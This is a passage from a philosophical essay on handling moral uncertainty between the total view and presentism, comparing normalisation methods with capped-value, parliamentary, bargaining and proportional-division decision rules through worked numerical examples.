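| 100 million | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 99.999999% | 99% |

At r = 1 million, the person-affecting view decides Protect and the total view decides Settle. Someone who is 99% sure of the total view should still reject Protect, and someone who is 98% sure of the person-affecting view should still accept Settle. This is compatible with equal influence, because broad normalisation is meant to equalise influence over all choices taken together. A view can still prevail where its stakes are unusually high and lose where they are unusually low.

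No value of r would prevent domination in both choices. The ratio of the total view's stake to its rival's is about a million times larger for Settle than for Protect, so the odds needed for the two choices always differ by that factor. Even at the most even-handed value, about 100,000, the thresholds are 99.9% and 0.1%. Giving the views equal influence in each separate choice requires narrow normalisation with just two options, which ignores stakes altogether.

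### Where the ratio comes from

The value of r depends heavily on how often someone might face a choice like Settle. Suppose almost all possible choices are between two options that differ by 2 units for living people and have no effect on the future. In these choices the standard deviation is 1 on both views. One possible choice in 25 million is between Keep and Settle, where the standard deviation is 50 on the person-affecting view and 5 billion on the total view. The average variances are

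total view: 1 + (5 × 10⁹)² / (25 × 10⁶) = about 10¹²

person-affecting view: 1 + 50² / (25 × 10⁶) = 1.0001

and the square root of their ratio gives r = 1 million. Without the rare choice r would be 1, so a one-in-25-million chance of facing Settle raises the threshold for Protect from 1% to 99.99%.

Normalising by the range gives a very different answer. The average range is 2 + 10¹⁰/(25 × 10⁶) = 402 on the total view and just over 2 on the person-affecting view, so r is 201. In choices between two options, mean difference and median deviation are proportional to the range, so they also give 201. Sepielli suggested pooling all conceivable options and equalising the gap between the best and the worst, which makes r about 100 million in the example.

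| Broad method | r | Credence needed for Protect | Credence needed for Settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average range of each choice | 201 | 67% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Average variance of each choice | 1 million | 99.99% | 1% |
| Range of all options pooled | about 100 million | 99.9999% | about 50% |

Variance normalisation takes away more of the total view's power than the average range does, because it squares the stakes before averaging. In the voting argument, this is because a view with enormous stakes in a choice is more likely to decide it and also gains more when it does. Although variance gave the absolutist theory less power than the range did, it can reduce the total view's power much more severely if its high stakes are concentrated in a few rare choices.

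Pooling the options is a problem for views such as necessitarianism, on which an option's value depends on its alternatives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring the spread within each choice before averaging.

How finely we divide up the options can also affect the result. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that adding an exact duplicate of an option can change the variance and the mean difference, but never the range. Suppose we list Settle twice, once with red rockets and once with blue. If every entry gets equal weight, Settle counts double. Splitting its original weight between the two copies would avoid this, but we would first have to decide which differences between options are irrelevant.

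### When the variance is infinite

The total view sets no limit on value, so its range over all possible options is infinite. According to MacAskill and colleagues, one advantage of normalising by variance is that it can handle many theories whose values have no limit, once we assign probabilities to options. But this works only if very large populations are sufficiently improbable.

Suppose every choice makes a difference of 1 unit on the person-affecting view, but may make a difference of 1, 10, 100 and so on, without limit, on the total view. Each tenfold increase in the difference multiplies its square by 100, so the average square, and therefore the variance, is finite only if each difference is less than a hundredth as likely as the one before. More generally, if the distribution is heavy-tailed, with the chance of a difference larger than x falling in proportion to 1/xᵃ, the variance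 is infinite whenever a is 2 or less.

Say that each tenfold increase is 30 times less likely than the last, which corresponds to an a of about 1.5. The average stake is then only about 1.45, but each further step adds more than three times as much to the average square as the one before. If we ignore all stakes above some cap, r is finite, but it depends almost entirely on where we put the cap:

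| Largest stake included | r | Credence needed for Protect | Credence needed for Settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | about 480 | 83% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10²⁰ | about 200,000 | 99.95% | 0.2% |
| 10³⁰ | about 82 million | 99.9999% | 45% |
| 10⁴⁰ | about 34 billion | 99.9999997% | 99.7% |

Without a cap, r grows without limit, and so do the odds needed for both choices. Any credence in the person-affecting view, however small, is then enough to make someone reject Protect and Settle. In the limit, normalising means dividing by an infinite standard deviation, which turns every finite difference on the total view into zero. The total view then can't even break a tie between two options that the person-affecting view ranks equally. The strict asymmetric view could lose its influence in the same way.

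Averaging the range of each choice would give r = 1.45 with the same prior, and a threshold for Protect of about 1.4%. Whether the total view should win easily or never win at all thus depends on which of two reasonable measures of spread is used. The average range too becomes infinite if each tenfold increase in the stakes is at most ten times less likely.

Priors can plausibly be this heavy-tailed. Estimates of the future population span tens of orders of magnitude, and a prior that spread credence evenly over those orders of magnitude would have a much heavier tail than the one in the table. Physics may well limit how many people can ever live. But a fundamental prior consists of credences held before any evidence, so discovering such a limit wouldn't make its variance finite unless the prior had already ruled out larger populations.

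## Objections to normalisation and the replies

Most of the problems critics have found with normalisation affect narrow methods, which rescale the views separately for each choice. Broad methods, which set one exchange rate for all choices, avoid these problems but need information that nobody has.

### Options nobody would choose

Under a narrow method, how two options rank can depend on what else is available. Sepielli (2013) raised this objection to Lockhart's range method in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*. Adding Settle to Keep and Protect changed how those two ranked, but the change in ranking made no difference to what anyone should choose, because the people affected should have chosen Settle anyway.

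Other cases are worse. Suppose someone with 60% credence in the total view can choose only Keep or Protect. A narrow method favours Protect. Now suppose they can also choose Neglect, in which the present generation lets an existing safeguard lapse. Neglect saves nothing and raises the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, so it is worth −10,000 on the total view and 0 on the person-affecting view.

Neither view ranks Neglect above Keep, but adding Neglect to the options widens the total view's range from 99 to 10,099 and leaves the person-affecting view's range at 1. After normalisation, Protect's advantage on the total view shrinks to about 0.01, while its disadvantage on the person-affecting view remains 1. Choosing Protect now requires a credence of about 99% in the total view, under either range or variance normalisation, so the same person should switch to Keep.

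One could reply that necessitarianism also lets a third option change how two others rank. But necessitarianism gives a reason for the change, since the third option can affect which people will exist whatever the agent does, and therefore who counts. Neglect changes only the units, not who counts or how well off anyone is under Keep or Protect. The objection doesn't apply to broad methods, because they set the exchange rate before any particular choice comes up.

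Variance normalisation is also sensitive to duplicates, as the example of the red and blue rockets showed. MacAskill and colleagues give a case with four options and two theories:

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

The variance is 54 on both theories, so they are already normalised. Suppose D can be done in two ways, with no morally relevant difference between them. Listing both raises the variance to 59.2 on the first theory and 66.2 on the second, so the second theory loses influence. Someone with 39% credence in the first theory should choose D before the split and A after it.

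MacAskill and colleagues, too, would split D's weight between its two versions. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this works only when we describe one option more finely. If a new option with the same value as D on every theory becomes available, it adds weight, and under a narrow method it can still change the result. Under a broad method, the prior already includes both options, so learning that the second is available changes nothing.

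### Going round in circles

Narrow methods can also give cyclic recommendations. An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this with three theories:

| Option | Theory R (credence 40%) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options, every narrow method gives the same result as a vote weighted by credence. Between A and B, the person should choose B, because theories with 70% of the credence rank it higher. Between B and C, they should choose C, again by 70% to 30%. But between C and A, they should choose A, by 60% to 40%.

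Views about population can produce the same cycle. The table gives the effects of three policies on living people and on future people with good and bad lives:

| Policy | Living people | Good future lives | Bad future lives | Total view | Presentism | Strict asymmetric view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | −3 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +23 | −4 | +20 | +1 | −3 |

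Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 30% in each of the others should choose B over A, C over B and A over C. If they instead gave a living person's well-being the same value on all three views, A, B and C would have expected values of 0.3, 4 and 7.4, and they should choose C whenever it was available. Any other fixed exchange rates would also rule out a cycle here, so broad methods avoid the problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think cycles are necessarily a decisive reason to reject narrow methods.

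The total view and presentism can't produce a strict cycle by themselves. Suppose someone has 60% credence in the total view. In a choice between two options, a narrow method follows the total view unless that view ranks them equally, in which case presentism decides. For the method to favour B over A, C over B and A over C, the total view would have to rank the favoured option in each pair at least as high as the other, which is possible only if it ranks all three equally. Presentism would then decide all three choices, and its ranking has no cycles. The same argument works with the credences reversed.

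If the person has exactly 50% credence in each view, one option beats another only if it is better on one view and at least as good on the other. This also rules out a strict cycle, but ties can still lead the person to a worse option. Suppose A is better than C on both views, but the views disagree about A and B, and about B and C, so both of those pairs are tied. The person may then swap A for B and B for C, ending up with C, which is worse than A on both views.

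Necessitarianism can produce a cycle on its own. In the earlier example of Adam and Eve, it gives the same cyclic verdicts as Thomas's theory. Someone nearly certain of necessitarianism could therefore face cycles under a broad method too, but normalisation would not be the cause.

### Plans that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory with Torpman in 2014, but now thinks it has a flaw that narrow normalisation shares. In his main case, someone has a credence of ½ in each of two theories, T1 and T2. They know that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which. Reading it will raise their credence in that theory to ½ + ε, where ε is less than ¼. They will then face one of two choices, depending on which theory the paper supports:

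| Theory the paper supports | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the paper supports is now the more probable one, and Up is better on that theory. Up is therefore the better choice under both range and variance normalisation.

Now suppose that T1 is true. The paper is evidence, so the probability that it supports T1 is ½ + ε, and the plan of always choosing Up has an expected value of

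(½ + ε) × 5 + (½ − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

This is less than 4 whenever ε is below ¼, whereas always choosing Down is worth 4. The calculation for T2 is the same. So before reading the paper, the person can be certain that always choosing Up has a lower expected value than always choosing Down, whichever theory is true. The argument does not require comparing value across theories, so it applies even if such comparisons are meaningless.

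We can give the case a population version by replacing T1 with the total view and T2 with presentism. If the paper supports the total view, the person can take 3 units from living people to give future people 4. If it supports presentism, they can give living people 1 unit at a cost of 4 to future people. When ε is 0.1, a narrow method recommends accepting either offer. Yet on each view, the plan of accepting whichever offer comes has an expected value of

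0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

compared with 0 for refusing both. With an exchange rate of 1, the formula N + p × F values the first offer at −3 + 0.6 × 4 = −0.6 and the second at 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6, so the person would rightly refuse both.

Making the choice depend on what the paper argues may seem artificial. In another of Gustafsson's cases, chance decides which of two choices the person faces, whatever they have read. In each choice, Up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and Down is worth 6 on both. A narrow method recommends Up when the more probable theory values it at 7. Following the method is worth 5 + 3ε on each theory. If ε is below ⅓, that is less than the 6 from always choosing Down.

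Someone might avoid the problem by normalising over whole plans at the start and then sticking to the best one. Gustafsson replies that this means ignoring new moral evidence and treating the starting point as special for no good reason. What the person should do would also depend on options they can no longer reach.

The sequential argument doesn't apply to broad methods, because their exchange rate stays fixed. A plan that is better on every theory then has a higher expected moral value, so the rule can't favour the worse plan. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly worry that if the rate changes as a person learns about their options, the person might have to make a choice knowing they would regret it.

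Gustafsson accepts that any fixed exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, avoids the problem. He objects to broad methods because they base the rate on a person's past priors, and he finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on those priors.

### Baker's argument about stakes

Baker argues that normalisation fails as a cure for fanaticism. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

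1. Normalisation aims to give equally probable theories equal influence over what someone should do.
2. If equally probable theories have equal influence, it makes no difference whether much more is at stake on one than on the other.
3. Sometimes this should make a difference.
4. Normalisation therefore avoids fanaticism only by making the rule insensitive to stakes, which is an unacceptable cost.

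To support the third premise, Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion that teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should devote far more time and money to helping others than to leisure. Readers who don't share this intuition can instead imagine someone with 50% credence that one act is extremely important and 50% credence that there is a very weak reason to do something else.

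The second premise is true of narrow methods when there are only two options. Broad methods let stakes matter, but only relative to what is usually at stake on the same theory. Suppose the person might face any of ten equally likely choices, and Singer's view and Dudeism disagree about all of them. On Dudeism, 1 unit is at stake in every choice. On Singer's view, 10 units are at stake in each of the first nine choices and 1,000 in the tenth. The average range is 109 on Singer's view and 1 on Dudeism, so a broad range method makes one Dudeist unit worth 109 of Singer's. If the person has equal credence in the two views, they should then follow Dudeism in the first nine choices, even though ten times as much is at stake on Singer's view in each of them. Broad variance normalisation makes one Dudeist unit worth about 316 of Singer's and gives the same verdicts.

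Baker may be too generous in granting that normalisation avoids fanaticism. In an earlier example, the broad method based on the average range still favoured Settle at any credence in the total view above 1 in 500,000.

MacAskill and colleagues could reply that they recommend normalisation only for theories with no common scale. If Singer's view and Dudeism have no common scale, it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one than on the other, so the third premise doesn't apply. This reasonably defends normalisation for theories that can't be compared, but it means normalisation can't be used to prevent fanaticism when theories can be compared, as the total view and presentism can.

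### A prior nobody can state

Broad methods are hard to apply because nobody can write down the prior they need. Narrow methods need only the available options. Baker notes that MacAskill and colleagues tentatively defend a narrow version in their book.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are offering a criterion of correct choice, not a procedure. They add that the prior exists even if nobody can state it. It might just be a psychological fact about the person, or there might be objective facts about what it should be.

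Ethicists often distinguish a criterion from a procedure. An act can do the most good even if nobody could have worked that out in advance. But the distinction is less helpful here, because theories of moral uncertainty are supposed to guide people who don't know which moral view is correct. "Do whatever the true moral view requires" is also a criterion, and people look for something else because they can't apply it when they are uncertain. The reply also fails for variance normalisation if the variance is infinite, because then no finite exchange rate exists.

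### Can anyone be unfair to a theory?

These objections leave open whether theories should have equal influence. Lockhart compared his method to an election in which every qualified voter's ballot counts equally, however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, found it implausible to treat theories equally when more is at stake according to some than others. The earlier objection that we owe fairness to people, not theories, needs qualifying, because someone might be "unfair" to Kantianism by having too little credence in it. But the remedy is to raise that credence, not to increase the theory's stakes.

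In defence of normalisation, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Suppose someone has 0.0001% credence in this view and is otherwise sure of utilitarianism. If they give saving a life the same value on both views, they should refuse to lie even to save billions of people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this perverse and compare the view to a "utility monster", a person whose preferences would settle every social decision unless we scaled them down.

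Scaling down a utility monster's preferences protects other people's interests, which we already know matter. Scaling down the total view is different because it helps living people at the expense of future people, and the decision-maker is unsure whether future people matter. Treating the two views fairly doesn't determine how much weight future people's interests should get.

Equal influence is a more sensible aim when theories have no common scale, because there are then no true stakes for normalisation to misrepresent. But the total view and presentism share an obvious unit, so Sepielli's side is stronger for this pair. In choices that affect only living people, exactly as much is at stake on the total view as on presentism. More is at stake on the total view in Settle because there are so many colonists, and each colonist's well-being counts the same as a living person's. The view about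 lying, by contrast, has so much influence because it gives extraordinary weight to a single lie.

Normalising the two views also means treating a living person as far more important on presentism than on the total view. For the choice between Keep, Protect and Settle, narrow normalisation makes a living person matter about 100 million times as much on presentism. Someone who believed this could hold an amplified version of presentism. But hardly anyone believes it, and wanting to give the views equal influence is not a reason to believe it.

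Normalisation also affects more than the cases that make domination worrying, which involve very low credences. Someone with 40% credence in the total view is not being fanatical if they choose Protect, because they give up 1 unit for a 40% chance that an expected gain of 100 units matters. Yet if Keep and Protect are the only options, they should still choose Keep under a narrow method, or under a broad method with an r of 100,000.

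Normalisation has one advantage for this pair of views. In the earlier example, someone who gave 1% of their presentist credence to a version with an exchange rate of 10,000 had to reject Protect because of that version. All amplified versions of presentism rank the options in the same order and with the same ratios, so normalisation gives them identical values and the unlikely version no longer has extra influence. But normalisation also discards whatever the person knows about the exchange rate. Someone who is sure that a living person matters equally on both views gets the same normalised values as someone who thinks the rate is 10,000.

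## Decision rules that limit the power of any one view

Normalisation rescales the stakes each view assigns. Someone who thinks those stakes are real, but doesn't want them to settle every choice, can keep them unscaled and change the decision rule instead.

Suppose this person has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in presentism, and a living person's well-being is worth the same on both. Protect has an expected moral value of 0.1 × 99 − 0.9 × 1 = 9 units. Settle has one of about a billion, so maximising expected moral value leads to Settle. Other rules lead elsewhere:

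| Rule | Choice at 10% credence in the total view |
|---|---|
| Follow the most probable view | Keep |
| Ignore credences below 1% | Settle |
| Cap value at 100 units | Protect |
| Square the chance of the better outcome | Settle |
| Go by what the person would want if each view were true | Depends on the person |
| Moral parliament | Keep |
| Nash bargaining | Depends on what happens without an agreement |
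| Divide resources by credence | Settle, in full or in part |

### Following the most probable view

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent acts on the view in which they have the highest credence. Here that is presentism, so they choose Keep, even if Settle would found a trillion colonies. The rule is easy to apply and needs no exchange rate, but it ignores stakes even when they plainly matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 60% sure that eating meat is fine, 40% sure that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly fonder of meat than of vegetarian food. My Favourite Theory gives this person no reason to abstain. Gustafsson's sequential argument, in which a plan turns out worse on every theory, also applies to the rule.

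A further problem is how to count theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, and 10% in ethical egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so egoism is the favourite. Similarly, if someone has 10% credence in the total view and splits the other 90% evenly among ten slightly different person-affecting views, the total view is the favourite and they should choose Settle, though they are 90% sure that it does nothing but harm.

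One can avoid this by comparing options instead of theories and choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Keep is again the choice under this rule, but the stakes still make no difference.

### Ignoring low credences

A cut-off discards every view whose credence is below some level and weighs the rest as before. If the cut-off is 1%, someone with a credence of 0.9% in the total view ignores that view and chooses Keep. At 1.1%, Settle has an expected value of about 110 million units, far more than Keep, so they choose Settle. An argument that barely changes someone's credence can therefore lead them to give up a tenth of their well-being instead of nothing.

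If someone has 10% credence in the view, a 1% cut-off does not stop Settle. A 20% cut-off would, but then the person would be ignoring a view they think has a one-in-ten chance of being true. How theories are counted is a problem here too. If the person splits their 10% equally among eleven versions of the view, each with a different critical level close to zero, each version gets about 0.9% and the 1% cut-off discards them all.

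The cut-off's effect also depends on which probabilities it covers. Protect has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. If the 1% cut-off also applies to chances like this, Protect is a pure loss even for someone who is certain of the total view. Settle is sure to found its colonies in the example, so the cut-off would rule out the small sacrifice Protect requires but not the large one Settle requires.

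Baker lists several objections that decision theorists have raised against a rule of ignoring small probabilities. One is that the rule would treat a gamble with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain gain of a penny as a free penny. Another is that it either prefers options that are worse in some cases and better in none, or leaves anyone who follows it open to exploitation through a series of trades that each look acceptable. A third is that it either fails to prevent fanaticism or produces circular preferences.

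Under "knowledge-first" decision theory, people may disregard possibilities that they know to be false, even if their credence in them isn't quite zero. This test might seem less arbitrary than a numerical cutoff, and it may deal with Pascal's mugger, since people arguably know that he has no secret powers. But Baker doubts that anyone knows the total view to be false, and a person who gives it 10% credence certainly can't claim to know that. He adds that amplified versions of a theory are especially hard to rule out, because their verdicts and explanations are the same as the original's.

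### Capping value and weighting risk

One could limit how much any view can contribute instead of discarding improbable views. The simplest way would be to insist that every serious moral theory has an upper limit on value. The total view has none, and Baker quotes Bradley Monton's point that one can always imagine more orphans to help, each of whom matters as much as those already counted. Some people may prefer a capped version of the total view, but any credence left in the uncapped version will still let it decide choices about large populations.

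Baker's more promising proposal leaves the theories alone and caps the decision-maker's response to them. His example is the function

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

where x is the value of an option on some theory. Small values pass through almost unchanged, but U never rises above 100 or falls below −100. The person then maximises the expected value of U:

| Option | U on the total view | U on presentism | Expected U at 10% credence |
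|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protect | 75.7 | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| Settle | 100 | −76.2 | −58.5 |

The person makes the small sacrifice and refuses the large one, which is probably what many people would hope for. But if the cap is above about 1,000 units, which is the whole lifetime well-being of the present generation, Settle comes first again. A cap of 100 also limits the value of benefits to living people. Doubling their lifetime well-being would be worth 100, only slightly more than the 99.5 for raising it by 30%.

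Baker objects to this loss of sensitivity in general. Suppose a person has 49% credence in a theory on which 100,000 units are at stake, and 51% credence in a rival on which 10,000 are at stake. Both amounts hit the cap, so the person follows the rival, even though ten times as much is at stake on a theory that is almost as probable.

The position of zero also starts to matter. With Keep at zero, U measures gains and losses from the status quo. If x instead measured the value of the whole outcome, the 10,000 future generations under Keep would already put the total view at its cap, and neither Protect nor Settle could add anything noticeable.

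Baker also worries that people should be unsure whether a cap is appropriate at all. Without a cap, Settle is better than Protect by about a billion units, and with one it is worse by about 65. If we could compare those two numbers, a credence of about 1 in 15 million in the uncapped rule would be enough to favour Settle. Baker says that nobody yet has a theory for resolving this kind of uncertainty, so the calculation doesn't refute the cap. One possible reply is that people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know which one it is. That reply is awkward for anyone who thinks people who are uncertain about morality need more guidance than being told to follow the correct theory.

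Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory changes the probabilities instead of the values. It starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so that an even chance of 10 units counts for 2.5 instead of 5. At 10% credence, the better outcome then gets a weight of 0.01:

Protect: −1 + 0.01 × 100 = 0

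Settle: −100 + 0.01 × 10¹⁰ = about 100 million

Squaring the probability makes Protect no better than Keep, but Settle still ranks highest. The person would have to raise the probability to the eighth power to make Settle no better than Keep. A 50% credence would then get a weight of 1/256, and someone evenly divided between the views would reject Protect. Baker argues more generally that if the function gives tiny probabilities any weight, large enough stakes will overcome it, and if it gives them none, it has all the problems of a cut-off.

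These difficulties are probably not specific to particular formulas. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under empirical uncertainty, every rule either lets tiny chances of huge gains decide, rules out accepting a very small loss of probability in exchange for a gain, however large, or ranks options inconsistently from one choice to another.

### What someone would want if a view were true

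Makins proposes weighing the person's own desires instead of each view's values, so the choice depends on how strong those desires are. At 10% credence in the total view, Settle beats Keep if the person's desire for the colonies, supposing the total view is true, is more than nine times as strong as their desire to avoid the sacrifice, supposing presentism is true. They should therefore prefer Settle at the ratio of 20 in the earlier example, but Keep at a ratio of 5. A much weaker desire would justify Protect, assuming they mind its sacrifice a hundredth as much as Settle's.

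The proposal covers more theories than expected moral value does. The Ten Commandments assign no numbers, but someone can still ask how much they would want to lie if the commandments were true. Richard Bradley, whose work on conditional desires Makins draws on, doubts that desires under different suppositions can be compared. Makins answers that people compare beliefs under different suppositions all the time, for instance when they ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test.

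The rule's drawback is that someone who wouldn't care about future people, even if they were certain that future people mattered, could satisfy it by always choosing Keep. Makins accepts this because he is describing instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people's choices serve their ends, and others can still criticise those ends. Domination also returns if anyone who judges an act to be right must have an overriding motive to do it, a view sometimes attributed to Plato. Makins thinks people who hold that view have little reason to complain about domination.

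### A parliament of delegates

The remaining rules are meant to produce a compromise between the views. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, though he called this a metaphor that probably wasn't exactly right. In Newberry and Ord's more developed version, the delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, but in fact the option with the most votes wins.

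The imaginary lottery gives a majority a reason to bargain with even a small minority, since every vote against the majority seems to add to its risk of losing. Deciding by the actual count prevents an option that almost nobody supports from winning by luck. Delegates in a real parliament would soon notice that no lottery takes place, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they keep believing in it.

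Of 100 delegates, ten represent the total view and 90 represent presentism. The delegates expect that if they fail to agree, there is a 10% chance of Settle, which presentists regard as an expected loss of 10 units. The presentists would therefore vote for Protect, which they regard as a loss of only 1. But the total-view delegates would refuse, because they would be giving up an expected billion units for 99. The presentists then vote for Keep, which wins by 90 votes to ten. If the minority had known that the majority was certain to win, they would have accepted Protect, but the majority would have had no reason to offer it.

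A smaller settlement programme, with a tenth of the colonies and a tenth of the cost, would be worth as much to both sides as the lottery they expect. If it did slightly better than the lottery, because the first colonies went to the best planets, both sides would prefer it and it would win unanimously.

The parliament doesn't need to compare units across views, and dividing a view into ten variants doesn't reduce its number of delegates. But like majority voting, the parliament can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Deciding each question separately can also lead to a series of choices that every delegate thinks is worse than another available series. Newberry and Ord note that a single session covering a lifetime of choices would avoid this, but that nobody could work out what it would decide.

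### Bargaining over a budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use negotiation without voting. They apply a version of John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which raises each view's gain from an option to the power of the credence in that view, multiplies the results, and selects the option with the highest product. A view's gain is the value it assigns to the option minus the value it assigns to the "disagreement point", which is what would happen if negotiation failed.

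The simplest case is a budget that can be divided in any proportion. Let c be the credence in the total view and x the share of the budget that goes to the colonies, with the rest going to living people. Assume that returns are linear, so that twice the money does twice the good, and that without an agreement nobody benefits and both views assign a value of zero. If the whole budget would be worth a on the total view when spent on colonies, and b on presentism when spent on living people, the product of the gains is

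(a × x)^c × (b × (1 − x))^(1−c) = a^c × b^(1−c) × x^c × (1 − x)^(1−c)

The first two factors don't depend on x, so they can't affect which x is best. The logarithm of the rest is c × ln x + (1 − c) × ln(1 − x), and it is highest where its slope is zero:

c/x = (1 − c)/(1 − x), which gives x = c

At 10% credence in the total view, a tenth of the budget goes to the colonies. Multiplying all the total view's values by a billion only multiplies the product by a constant, so the share stays the same and nobody has to find an exchange rate between the views. Dividing presentism into ten variants doesn't change the share either, because the variants' powers add up to presentism's original power.

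This assumes that the total view gives no value to the money spent on living people, when in fact it does. For the colonies the correction is negligible. For spending on extinction risk, where each unit is worth 100 to future people, the share becomes

x = c − (1 − c)/99

which is 9.1% at a credence of 10% and nothing at a credence of 1%. So the share reaches zero at exactly the threshold credence for Protect.

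The result of bargaining also depends on which decisions are grouped together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to extinction-risk reduction or to local homeless people. The donation is the much more important choice under utilitarianism, while the killing is under common-sense morality. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with each view's worst option as the disagreement point, she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one choice, she should let the two die and donate to extinction-risk reduction, which is nearly the best combination on both views. The second answer is clearly better, but a rule that works only when people consider all their choices together has little practical use.

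### What happens without an agreement

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if talks broke down. There are no actual talks between moral theories, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to stipulate a disagreement point. They consider doing nothing, giving each view its worst available option, and drawing lots between the views, with each view's chance equal to the credence in it.

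The choice makes an enormous difference. Take Keep and an indivisible sacrifice that costs living people s units, and allow the person to make the sacrifice with some probability q. Let D be what living people would lose without an agreement, compared with Keep, and suppose that future people would then fare as they do under Keep. The gain on presentism is D − s × q. The gain on the total view also includes D, but when the future stakes are as large as they are in Settle, D is negligible and the gain is almost exactly proportional to q. The product is then highest at about

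q = c × D/s

or at q = 1 if this is greater than 1. For Settle, where s is 100, a credence of 10% gives these results:

| What living people would lose without an agreement | Chance of choosing Settle |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because Keep would follow | 0% |
| 100 units, as under Settle | 10% |
| 500 units, half their lifetime well-being | 50% |
| 1,000 units, all of it | 100% |

The number of colonies doesn't appear in the formula, so the total view can't win just because the future is large. But it can still win outright at a low credence if a breakdown would be bad enough for living people. With Protect, where D is no longer negligible on the total view, a credence of 2% is enough if living people would lose 100 units in a breakdown. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore say that bargaining resists fanaticism but is not immune to it. They find it unclear whether real cases meet the condition,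 since nothing settles what the disagreement point should be.

Options that nobody would choose can also change the result. In a choice between Keep and Protect, using each view's worst option as the disagreement point gives Protect a 10% chance. Adding Neglect, which is worth −10,000 on the total view, makes Keep look like a large gain on that view, and Protect's chance falls to zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is no better than some other option on any view and worse on at least one. They point out that normalisation can use the same approach.

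The result also depends on whether lotteries are allowed. With all three options available and each view's worst option as the disagreement point, a lottery with a 10% chance of Settle and a 90% chance of Keep has the highest product. Protect is left out because even a 1 in 100 million chance of Settle is worth slightly more than Protect on the total view, with almost no expected loss to living people. But if the person will not leave such a decision to chance, Keep and Settle both have a product of zero, because Keep gives no gain on the total view and Settle gives none on presentism. Protect then has the highest product at any credence between 0 and 1.

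Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than maximising expected value with normalised views. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they leave the question open.

### Dividing resources by credence

Some philosophers start by asking how to divide resources between moral theories. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. A natural proposal is to split the money 60/40. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this idea Proportionality and note that some large philanthropists appear to follow it.

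The rule's implications for Settle depend on which resources are divided. If all 1,000 units that the present generation has are divided, a credence of 10% in the total view assigns it 100 units, exactly what Settle requires. The person should then choose Settle in full, just as they would by maximising expected moral value. If only a budget of 100 units is divided, the total view's share is 10 units, enough for a tenth of the colonies.

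Dividing resources in proportion to credence can give a view more influence than maximizing expected moral value does. At a credence of 0.1%, the total view gets 1 of 1,000 units, which is enough to fund Protect. Expected moral value favors Protect only when that credence is above 1%. Proportional division prevents one view from controlling all the resources, but it also gives a view a share when its stakes are too small to justify the spending.

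Shares spent separately can also cancel each other out. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, one adds as many births as the other prevents, and the money is wasted. Malaria nets would be better on both views, so Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should spend all her savings on nets. They conclude that dividing resources between views has to involve bargaining. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes a similar procedure, in which imaginary agents receive resources in proportion to credence and then negotiate. Lloyd's approach also allows trades and contracts.

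### When the choice cannot be divided

Proportionality gives no guidance on choices between discrete options. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the case of someone with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Pushing him 10% of the way would not partly satisfy either theory.

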